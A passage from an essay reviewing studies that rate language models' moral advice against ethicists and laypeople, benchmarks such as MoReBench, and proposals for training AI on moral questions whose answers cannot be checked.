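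This defence fits the evidence well and keeps most of what Singer claimed. It also makes the example of ethicists less encouraging for anyone who hopes that greater intelligence will reveal basic moral premises, because ethicists show that people can get much better at reasoning about ethics without their immediate verdicts becoming noticeably more reliable.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training people with feedback could reduce bias more than telling them to think harder. For example, someone could tell an ethicist that her judgment about a trolley problem depended on the order in which she saw the cases and ask her to try again, though nobody could tell her whether her judgment was true. Schwitzgebel thinks this might make philosophers' answers more stable, but he warns that the stable answers could have nothing to do with the moral truth.

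## Language models' moral advice rated against ethicists

People who ask for moral advice usually can't check whether it is right, so they have to judge whether it seems good. Several research teams have used such judgments to compare language models with students, laypeople and professional ethicists, and the models have mostly been rated at least as highly. Many of these studies tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, or other models of about that age. They are now out of date as measurements of what AI can do, but such ratings are still just as hard to interpret.

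### GPT-4 and a class of students

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 299 American adults read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student wrote the other. The researchers picked the best student answers from a philosophy class of 68, but always used GPT-4's first answer. They didn't tell the participants that a machine had written any of the passages, and only seven participants guessed that one had.

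Participants compared the passages on ten qualities, including which one they agreed with more and which writer seemed more intelligent. A participant's score for each quality could range from −10, for choosing GPT-4 every time, to +10, for choosing the student every time. The median overall score was −1.4. On average, people agreed with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than with the student, and considered it more intelligent in about three more. Neither seemed more compassionate. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect size (r = −0.64), but this mainly reflects how consistently people favoured GPT-4, not by how much.

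The preference provides little evidence about disputed moral questions. In the robbery case, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the victim's right to safety and autonomy. Both judged the robbery wrong, so anyone who preferred GPT-4's answer preferred its explanation.

### An advice columnist as the standard

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared his advice on 50 dilemmas with that of GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated the advice without knowing that an AI had written some of it. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more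 moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The team had earlier asked 501 people to compare the older GPT-3.5-turbo with ordinary people, and they rated it slightly higher.

GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage, because some of the columns appeared before its training data ended and the data could have included Appiah's answers. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, had avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the Times published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, report that study's results alongside a larger experiment.

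The 2023 raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 ethics experts (academics and clergy). None of them knew who wrote which advice. Some rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7, and GPT-4 averaged 0.11 points more than Appiah, which was not a statistically significant difference (d = 0.08). Others saw both pieces and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 57% of the time overall (60% for the online group, 51% for the students, and 56% for the experts).

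Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts find the two kinds of advice equally valuable, but this is hard to establish with so few experts. Only 11 made direct choices, and their choices are consistent with a true preference rate for GPT-4 of anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

In the larger experiment, 642 people recruited online each considered five of the dilemmas, under one of three conditions:

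| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The researchers attribute most of the rise from 27% to 47% to people seeing how good the advice was, but acknowledge that the question also changed. The first group said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI, while the others said which advice was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question about the same advice, so that comparison is more reliable. Naming the sources lowered GPT-4's figure by about seven percentage points. Ratings given with the sources named therefore partly measure people's opinion of the adviser, though it may be reasonable to trust a philosopher more than a machine.

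Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5 models, which are even older. People agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. In dilemmas like the footbridge case, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with human ones, but tended to think the answers they agreed with came from humans. Perhaps they marked down answers they thought were a machine's, or perhaps they assumed a machine had written the answers they disliked. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people were persuaded as much by language models as by human advisers, even though they rated the humans as more trustworthy.

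### Whether style explains the ratings

Some critics think that people are responding to how models write. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in *Scientific Reports*, the journal that published the experiment with students, attributes GPT-4's apparent moral superiority to its language.

The original materials make this plausible. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief. In the robbery case, GPT-4 wrote about "a cycle of addiction and harm", which sounds more like a textbook than like a student. When the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written half the passages, 80% of participants could identify its work more than half the time. About 70% said the two kinds of passage differed in word choice, and as many mentioned length.

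Style may also explain part of GPT-4o's advantage over Appiah. The model used more moral and positive language than he did, though according to The Decoder this wasn't the only factor. The 2023 study reduced the difference in style by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but its raters still judged the advice and the writing together. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch says that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its ethical advice is good.

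A defender of the models can reply that style is part of good advice. A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home may be helped by a kind letter that sets out clearly what she owes him and what she owes her children, although its tone is not evidence that moving him is the right decision. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study suggesting that trust in an AI adviser depends on how well its tone fits the seriousness of the situation.

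Good writing can also make faults harder to notice. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models tended to favour inaction, and to answer "no" more often than "yes" even when the situations were logically identical. Suppose a model answers "no" both when a man asks whether he should tell his sister about her husband's affair and when he asks whether he should keep it from her. The two answers contradict each other, but a rater who reads only one might give it full marks.

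### Cases that don't point out what matters

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that most test cases already pick out the morally relevant details for the model. Their writers usually leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" or "lie" that signal what is wrong. In real life, someone who comes across an injured stranger also sees the weather and the stranger's clothes, and has to recognize that the injury is what matters.

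The researchers tested five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. In their first experiment, 590 people compared pairs of answers to 12 published cases. Six language models had written some of the answers, and laypeople had written the others. The researchers used only the best lay answer to each case, and the questions called all the writers "participants". From these choices they calculated a score, b, for each model on each skill, with laypeople at 0. The score gives the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the layperson's:

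chance of preferring the model = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying relevant features, which means raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14, which corresponds to about 53%. Four of the six models did significantly better than laypeople on this skill, and none did significantly worse on any of the five skills.

The second experiment used 586 new raters and 12 new cases, which omitted the loaded words and included irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying relevant features fell to −0.35, or about 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model also did significantly worse than laypeople, at about 45% and 47%, while the other three models did about as well as laypeople. No model was significantly worse than laypeople at either of the later steps, explaining why features mattered and reaching a conclusion.

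The second experiment also included answers from nine professional philosophers, who did not do significantly better than laypeople on any skill. This fits the evidence that ethicists' verdicts are no more reliable than other people's, but the raters were also laypeople and could have missed a better moral analysis if recognizing one takes training. Kilov and colleagues note that differences in style may also have influenced the raters, and suggest that future researchers have models rephrase the human answers or humans rephrase the models' answers.

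A follow-up with eight newer models gave a more favourable result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked the models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then added unrelated emotional stories, irrelevant details or old chat conversations, and asked again. The models often listed a different number of features, but the content stayed much the same, as measured by an automatic comparison of meaning.

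This is good evidence that irrelevant material doesn't easily distract newer models. It doesn't show that they identify the right features, because a model that overlooked the hens in every case about eggs would also be consistent. The researchers assume, based on earlier comparisons with people, that models do well on the simple versions, so human judgment is still the standard.

### Advice that seems good and advice that is right

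Researchers rely on human judgment because they have no independently established correct answers against which to score moral judgments. They have measured whether advice seems good, whether the public agrees with it and whether experts agree with it. These questions differ from each other and from whether the advice is true, which researchers have not measured.

Most of the studies so far measured how good advice seems. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) instead measured agreement with the public, comparing two models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. A model can therefore rank acts much as the public does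 and still disagree about how good or bad most of them are.

Other researchers use experts as the standard. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) compares models with expert opinions on 196 dilemmas. Some newer benchmarks score answers against rubrics, or lists of weighted criteria, that philosophers have written, though Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think one of these benchmarks understates what models can do. The limits of using experts as the standard are clearest in MedEthEx, an early system that Schuster and Kilov describe. It was trained on one medical ethicist's verdicts to predict what she would say about new cases, so even perfect predictions would have repeated all her mistakes.

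These measures can be far from the truth. Suppose a parent asks whether it is all right to buy eggs from caged hens for a school cake sale. One adviser says it is fine and another says it is wrong. Of 100 members of the public, 80 think it is fine, and so do 6 of 10 ethicists. Each member of the public gives 6 points out of 7 to advice they agree with and 2 to advice they don't. The first adviser's average is (80 × 6 + 20 × 2) / 100, or 5.2, and the second's is 2.8.

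| | Says it is fine | Says it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average public rating | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Agreement with the public | 80% | 20% |
| Agreement with ethicists | 60% | 40% |
| Correct if buying the eggs is wrong | No | Yes |
| Correct if buying the eggs is fine | Yes | No |

If buying the eggs is wrong, the adviser who is right comes last on all three measures, and a program that looks up and repeats the most common opinion could come first. The ratings would be exactly the same if buying the eggs were fine, so we can't use them to determine whether it is wrong.

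*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people tend to distrust moral advisers who give utilitarian advice. If the utilitarian answers are correct, ChatGPT's advice on these dilemmas improved in a way that may make people trust it less.

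Real raters are more open-minded than the ones in the example, and can recognize a good point they wouldn't have thought of. The parent may learn how little space a caged hen has, or see that her reason for ignoring hens would also apply to her dog. High ratings from attentive people are therefore some evidence that an adviser is good at finding relevant facts and inconsistencies. They are much weaker evidence that the adviser is right about basic premises, such as how much a hen's suffering matters, because raters can judge those only by their own intuitions.

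Schuster and Kilov discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which some AI researchers use to explain how a system can learn to outperform the people who trained it. If 900 people judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. But if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority will be right about 0.1% of the time. So on a question where most people share a prejudice, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

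The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related objection to the comparisons with Appiah. He told Scientific American that a reader who spends little time on a dilemma may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that the average opinion of casual online raters is more reliable than Appiah's. His objection is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4o knows more about ethics than Appiah does. But Appiah's answers aren't a ground truth either, since other ethicists would disagree with some of them.

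### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

People may also give an AI moral credit just for being intelligent. Myers and Everett tested this in nine studies with 3,895 people, reported in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* In one, 353 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, described as having very high or very low intelligence. The researchers told them that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. Participants then rated Tom or OmegaAI on moral competence, such as understanding moral norms and foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and on moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm.

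People expected the more intelligent agent to be more morally competent and more morally motivated. Setting aside variation due to other factors, the difference in intelligence accounted for about 50% of the variation in ratings of moral competence and 16% of the variation in those of moral motivation. In another study, participants read that a breakthrough had made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. They then rated the agent's moral motivation higher than before, by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom.

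This is consistent with the preference for human advice that Meincke and colleagues found. In the study of 353 people, participants rated Tom above OmegaAI on both moral measures, so people can trust humans more than machines and still expect a cleverer machine to be more moral. This expectation might also have affected the comparison with students, where GPT-4's largest advantage was in seeming intelligent. Participants impressed by its intelligence may have assumed it was trustworthy and virtuous too.

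If the orthogonality thesis is true, inferring moral motivation from intelligence is riskier than inferring moral competence, because a system could become much better at achieving its goals without caring more about anyone. Myers and Everett consider it more reasonable to expect a more intelligent AI to be more morally competent. But one of their questions about competence was how well the agent knows "the moral norms we have". An AI could know those norms better than any human, and give advice that people rate very highly, without knowing whether the norms are correct.

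## Whether moral reasoning improves as models become more capable

If a more intelligent AI understands morality better, as many people expect, stronger models should do better on tests of moral reasoning. Whether they do depends on which ability a test measures. Suppose a nurse asks an AI whether to report a colleague who made a dangerous mistake. A more capable model might be better at listing what matters, such as future patients, the colleague's family and the hospital's rules. It might weigh these considerations more consistently, so that rewording the question doesn't change its advice. Or it might more often be right about whether to report the colleague. Researchers have thoroughly tested how well models list relevant considerations, but have only partly tested how consistently they weigh them, and have not tested whether their moral conclusions are true.

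### How MoReBench scores an answer

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas for *MoReBench*. In 59% of them an AI advises a person, and in the rest it decides for itself. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write a rubric for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, weighted from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critically important point.

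In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit. The team could collect medical data there that might save lives, but Alex, its strongest climber, has early signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns credit for the good points it makes and the faults it avoids:

score = 100 × (weights of good points made + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

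The formula ignores minus signs, so a fault with a weight of −3 counts as 3. Three of the criteria for this dilemma are reaching a clear conclusion (+3), considering that turning back could cost the project its funding (+2), and recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague (−3). If these were the only criteria, an answer that didn't mention the funding would score 100 × (3 + 3) / (3 + 2 + 3), or 75, whether it told the team to turn back or to push on.

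Chiu and colleagues intended this, because they think such dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. To check that the rubrics didn't favour one side, they asked experts to write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The average scores for the two sets, 53 and 55, did not differ significantly.

An AI, GPT-oss-120b, did the marking. It agreed with the experts' marking about as well as they agreed with one another.

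### Size and scores

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models and scored both their final answers and their thinking traces, the text a model produces before it answers. They compared these scores with results on four well-known benchmarks of user preference, general reasoning, mathematics and coding. Trace scores hardly correlated with any of the benchmarks (r from −0.245 to 0.216), while correlations for final answers ranged from −0.115 to 0.429.

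The sample of 14 models is small, so the measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67. The results are evidence against a very close link between moral reasoning scores and general ability, but a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

The largest model in a family also did not have the best traces. The table compares the largest model in each of five families with the one that scored highest:

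| Model | Score | Length (characters) | Length-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 3,895 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.0 | 4,492 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 1,272 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.1 | 1,898 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 2,705 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4 | 2,512 | 16.5 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 50.8 | 1,272 | 39.9 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 57.7 | 2,338 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8 | 3,164 | 22.1 |
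| Qwen3-30B | 70.3 | 3,691 | 19.0 |

Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models can do more of their reasoning internally, while smaller ones have to write out the steps, which gives the marker more to credit. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) give the same explanation in a post about the benchmark, also titled *MoReBench*. They add that some companies now show only summaries of a model's thinking, which could make confused reasoning look orderly.

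To correct for length, Chiu and colleagues multiplied each score by 1,000 and divided it by the average number of characters. The largest model then came first in every family except Gemini. But this correction favors short traces so heavily that the corrected scores are a poor measure of quality. A model that scored 25 with traces of 500 characters would get a corrected score of 50, higher than any model's in the study.

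Final answers are a fairer comparison, since users see them in full. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces but 74.3 on its answers, slightly above GPT-5, so its low trace score may reflect what Google displays more than how the model reasons. On final answers, the largest model led in two of the five families and was less than 2.5 points behind the leader in the other three. Size therefore made little difference among these models, all of which were fairly capable.

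Handoko and colleagues also conclude that models avoid harm but may be illogical. The traces met 81% of the harmlessness criteria but only 48% of those about integrating considerations logically. This comparison favors harmlessness, because avoiding a fault is easier than making a particular point. In the climbing case, both harmlessness criteria describe faults, so an empty trace would meet them.

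### Asking models to write the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar think these results understate what models know. A good answer follows one line of thought and leaves some relevant considerations out, so a low score may show only that the model was selective. They therefore gave models the same task as the experts, writing a rubric, and measured how much of the experts' rubrics the models' versions captured in 100 of the dilemmas:

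| Model | Share of experts' rubrics captured | Score of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The last four models are small enough to run on a good laptop, yet two of them captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Perhaps the considerations that matter in such dilemmas are common knowledge, which even a small model learns from human writing. Or perhaps the measure is too lenient, since a vague criterion such as "considers everyone affected" might count as capturing several specific ones. Either way, these results give little reason to think that much greater capability brings a much better list.

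The models differed more in their answers. The three frontier models scored about 70 and the small ones about 55, so greater capability seems to help a model use the considerations it can list.

Models also listed points that the experts had left out. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4's rubric included the point that the journalist might be biased as a lifelong fan, which the experts' rubric did not. But it omitted the experts' point that the other band members might be blameless. Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models with the experts on 100 dilemmas and counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts'. Many of the models' extra points were about practical steps or how to present the reasoning. The models and the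 experts contributed about equally on harms and benefits.

Zhu and Lazar also blame the experts' rubrics for part of the shortfall. Chiu and colleagues had told the experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 judged many too specific. One required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with "an unclear path forward". The revised criterion requires only that the answer address the practical implications of declining medication. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 44% of the criteria this way, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

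Zhu and Lazar make a good case that a score of 70 does not indicate poor moral reasoning, since the experts' own 500-word arguments scored only 53 to 55 on the original rubrics. The rise to 89 is less impressive, because general criteria are easier to meet. On the revised criteria, the success rates of five models they examined more closely rose from 52–59% to 94–97%.

A test no longer separates strong models from weak ones when almost every model passes. The very small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 on the revised rubrics, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both versions. Developers have since released more capable models, but even a far better one could gain only about ten points on such a test.

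A rubric that rewards what most good answers include also gives no credit to a very intelligent reasoner for noticing something morally important that everyone else has missed. High scores can therefore show that a model reasons about morality as well as competent people do, but not that it reasons better.

### Weighing considerations consistently

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tested how models reason from given values and found a clearer benefit from size. It used dilemmas such as that of a doctor whose terminally ill patient wants help to die. Given a value such as sanctity, a model had to work out what rule the value implied in that case, perhaps that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life. It then had to judge whether a particular action was consistent with the rule. The models also had to assess examples of this reasoning written by OpenAI's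 GPT-4o models.

Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 open models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Size and model family together accounted for 83% of the variation in scores. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rose from 39.6 for the smallest model to 62.2 for the 32-billion-parameter model, then fell to 58.7 for the largest. Models were better at applying a rule than at deriving one from a value.

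This is compatible with the results from MoReBench, since moral reasoning may improve a good deal as models grow from very small to moderately large and much less after that, at least on tests this easy. The scores are somewhat rough, because Galatolo and colleagues relied partly on an automatic marker that was right about 75% of the time. The test also took the values as given. A model could get full marks for showing that helping the patient die violates the sanctity of life without knowing whether it is wrong to help. The improvement with size was in inference, which few people doubted intelligence would help.

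A model can reason well about one case and still weigh the same considerations differently in the next. Zhu and Lazar cite two studies that found problems of this kind. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that models show stronger versions of human biases in moral decisions. Their study produced the finding, mentioned earlier, that models tend to favour inaction and to answer "no" however the question is worded. Andrew Shaw and colleagues reported in 2026 that irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

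Kilov and colleagues, by contrast, found that irrelevant material hardly changed which moral features newer models listed. The studies used different models and methods, but both findings could be correct. After reading a sad story about someone else, a model might still notice that the nurse's colleague has children and that patients are at risk, but give more weight to the children than it otherwise would.

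Researchers can test consistency without knowing the right answer, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did when they changed the order of cases for philosophers. Researchers could test whether greater capability makes models more consistent by giving each new generation the same pairs of logically equivalent questions and counting the contradictions. A falling count would be progress in correcting errors.

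### Whether the reasons are more than rhetoric

Zhu and Lazar also discuss a distinction that Julia Haas and colleagues drew in 2026 between moral performance and moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally acceptable, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them acceptable. A model that advises the nurse to report her colleague only because similar texts usually end that way might do well on familiar cases but badly on unfamiliar ones. Haas and colleagues think current tests establish moral performance at most.

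In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that models have learned only how mature moral reasoning sounds. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and used other models to assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. About half of human adults reason at stage 4, but 86% of the models' answers fell into stages 5 and 6, where people appeal to abstract principles. Model size explained only about 5% of the variation in stage. Ministral 8B, a small model, averaged 5.17, almost the same as GPT-4o's 5.22.

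The results show that even small models can easily produce the language of universal principles, so using it is poor evidence of moral insight, though this doesn't mean the language is empty. Kasat and colleagues expected a genuine reasoner to resemble human adults and to advance through the stages as it grew, but an AI that learned from philosophers' writing need not develop as a child does.

Kasat and colleagues also report that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that belonged to a lower stage, which they consider incoherent. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices, and people can defend either choice by appealing to universal principles. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether a model's moral reasoning is genuine.

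Chiu and colleagues tested more directly whether the stated reasoning matters by replacing three models' thinking traces with arguments written by experts. The models changed their choice between 81% and 92% of the time when the argument supported the opposite choice, but at most about 10% of the time when it supported the choice they had already made. The text in the trace therefore influences what a model decides.

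However, the models usually agreed with a well-written argument for either side. This may make them seem more easily persuaded than they are, because the argument appeared where the model's own reasoning would normally be, as if it had already reached that conclusion. But it means that a model's decision can follow from its reasoning even when the reasoning leads to the wrong conclusion.

### Being right

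By design, the rubrics don't measure whether models reach true conclusions. Chiu and colleagues also asked models to reason within each of five moral theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics. GPT-5's final answers scored between 76 and 81 on all five. These theories conflict in many cases, so they can't all be right, and arguing well for each doesn't show that a model can tell which one is true.

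Models with different moral priorities could also do equally well. Chiu and colleagues compared the 14 models' scores with how highly each model ranked 16 values, such as privacy, justice and care, and found no significant correlations. With so few models, they could have missed some correlations, but we would expect this result from a test that measures the quality of an argument and not the truth of its premises.

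Other tests do favour particular moral views. *MORU*, which its makers call a benchmark for generalized moral compassion, scores models on qualities including caution towards new kinds of entity. GPT-5.2 scored 84.4, the smaller GPT-5 Mini 81.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67.6. If we ought to be cautious about harming unfamiliar minds, a model that scores higher on that quality is closer to the moral truth. Someone who thinks machines could never have moral standing would see that caution as a mistake, and we can't tell from the scores who is right.

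A model could therefore improve on every test described here without getting closer to the truth about a disputed premise. Suppose it treats a hen's pain as mattering a thousandth as much as a person's. It could mention the hen's pain whenever it was relevant, give it that weight in every case and explain its reasoning clearly. If the true figure were a half, its judgments about nearly every farm would be badly wrong, and becoming more consistent would lead it to make the same error more reliably.

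## Proposals for training AI on moral questions that cannot be checked

Developers can't train an AI to answer moral questions correctly by rewarding correct answers, because nobody has a list of them. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay by Bentham's Bulldog for the research group Forethought, considers what developers could do instead. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. This is a rough personal estimate and doesn't specify a date. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that AIs that fell short would probably still be closer to the truth than humans are.

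Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students at philosophy, and expects later models to surpass the best philosophers at finding objections and stating claims precisely. But excellent philosophers still disagree, so the essay explores ways to do better. Each proposal works only if moral truth can influence the AI's beliefs at some point.

### Knowledge that nobody can check

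People already know things they can't verify, which is one reason for optimism. For example, they know that stars still exist after moving too far away for us ever to see them again. They also know that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, though no observation could rule that out. Bentham's Bulldog argues that developers could plausibly copy in AI whatever gives people such knowledge.

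The stars are the easier example to explain, because we have studied many nearer stars and have no reason to think stars vanish when they leave our view. The five-minute universe is a better example for an optimist. It predicts exactly what we observe, so if we know it is false, we can know which of two theories to reject even when both pass all the same tests.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that claims we can't check can't be known. But our reason for rejecting the five-minute universe, perhaps that it is needlessly complicated, doesn't help us work out how much a hen's pain matters. Bentham's Bulldog also gives a moral example, that average utilitarianism is false. This theory ranks populations by their average happiness, so it implies that if everyone were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement. Many people find that absurd, but to say we know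 the theory is false, we have to trust that intuition, and the reliability challenge is to explain why we should.

### Competence by default

Developers may not need to do anything special. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a superintelligent AI might become good at philosophy as a side effect of learning to reason in general, as people did. The argument from mathematics relies on a similar assumption. Bentham's Bulldog is uncertain that this would happen, because reflection might make an AI's beliefs more consistent without correcting its mistaken starting points.

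An AI trained on moral questions that cannot be checked would have to learn moral truths either from human writing or by grasping them through reason, as FitzPatrick thinks people can. Researchers can't directly test whether an AI grasps moral truths through reason, but they have tested whether generally capable models are better at judging philosophical arguments.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) collects short arguments on subjects including ethics, along with criticisms that experts rated from 0 to 1. One argument is meant to derive an "ought" from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the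 premise only reports what she believes. The experts rated this criticism between 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better criticism, which the experts rated at least 0.95, is that calling all her beliefs true already commits us to her beliefs about what people ought to do.

More capable models generally made fewer mistakes of this kind. When models ranked criticisms of the same argument, GPT-5's average error was 0.080, compared with 0.146 for the older GPT-4o and 0.173 for random ratings. But extra reasoning before answering hardly helped. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn to reason at length mainly from mathematics and coding, and that this training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

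Those were 2025 models, and later ones have improved. In August 2026 Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, which combines an expanded version of this test with tests of consistency and decision theory. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and they consider about 91 the highest achievable score. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

This is good evidence that skill in judging arguments improves with general capability. However, as Epoch AI explains, the index's argument section measures how closely a model's ratings match experts' ratings, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. Cooper and colleagues chose to rate arguments because people agree about them more readily than about conclusions. Someone can explain the mistake about Aunt Dahlia to a person with any moral view, but a model that never made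 such mistakes could still be wrong about hens.

General capability also doesn't guarantee good judgment in open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

### AIs that grade their successors

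The essay's second proposal relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write. For example, it is easier to see that Parfit's work is excellent than to produce anything like it. Philosophers would grade AIs, and developers would train the AIs to earn higher grades. If this produced AIs that were somewhat better philosophers than their graders, those AIs could grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

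Each generation of graders would have to recognize work better than its own. This is plausible for arguments, since many philosophers who would never have thought of Gettier's counterexamples could see at once that they worked. It is more doubtful for basic premises, because a grader who reads that a hen's pain matters half as much as a person's can compare the claim only with other moral judgments. Unless the AIs develop some moral insight during the process, whatever they learn about moral truth has to come from the first philosophers and the AIs' original training.

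A small bias in the grading could also have a large effect. Suppose graders compare equally well-argued papers, one concluding that hens matter a great deal and the other that they hardly matter. They try to ignore the conclusions, but they prefer the second kind of paper 52% of the time because it sounds more sensible. Each round of training then multiplies the odds that an AI will defend that conclusion by 52/48. If the first AIs defend the two conclusions equally often, and each generation of graders inherits the same slight preference, then:

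odds after n rounds = (0.52 / 0.48)ⁿ

The share of papers concluding that hens hardly matter would rise from 52% after one round to 69% after ten and 92% after thirty, without the graders becoming any more biased. The AIs might also have become much better at avoiding fallacies and answering objections, so they would seem to be steadily improving as philosophers.

Better graders might correct the bias. If each generation halved the preference it inherited, to 51%, then 50.5% and so on, the share would level off at about 54%. But the graders would first have to recognize the preference as a bias. Perhaps they preferred those papers because hens really do matter very little, in which case the same process would lead the AIs towards the truth. Nobody could tell from the grades alone which was happening.

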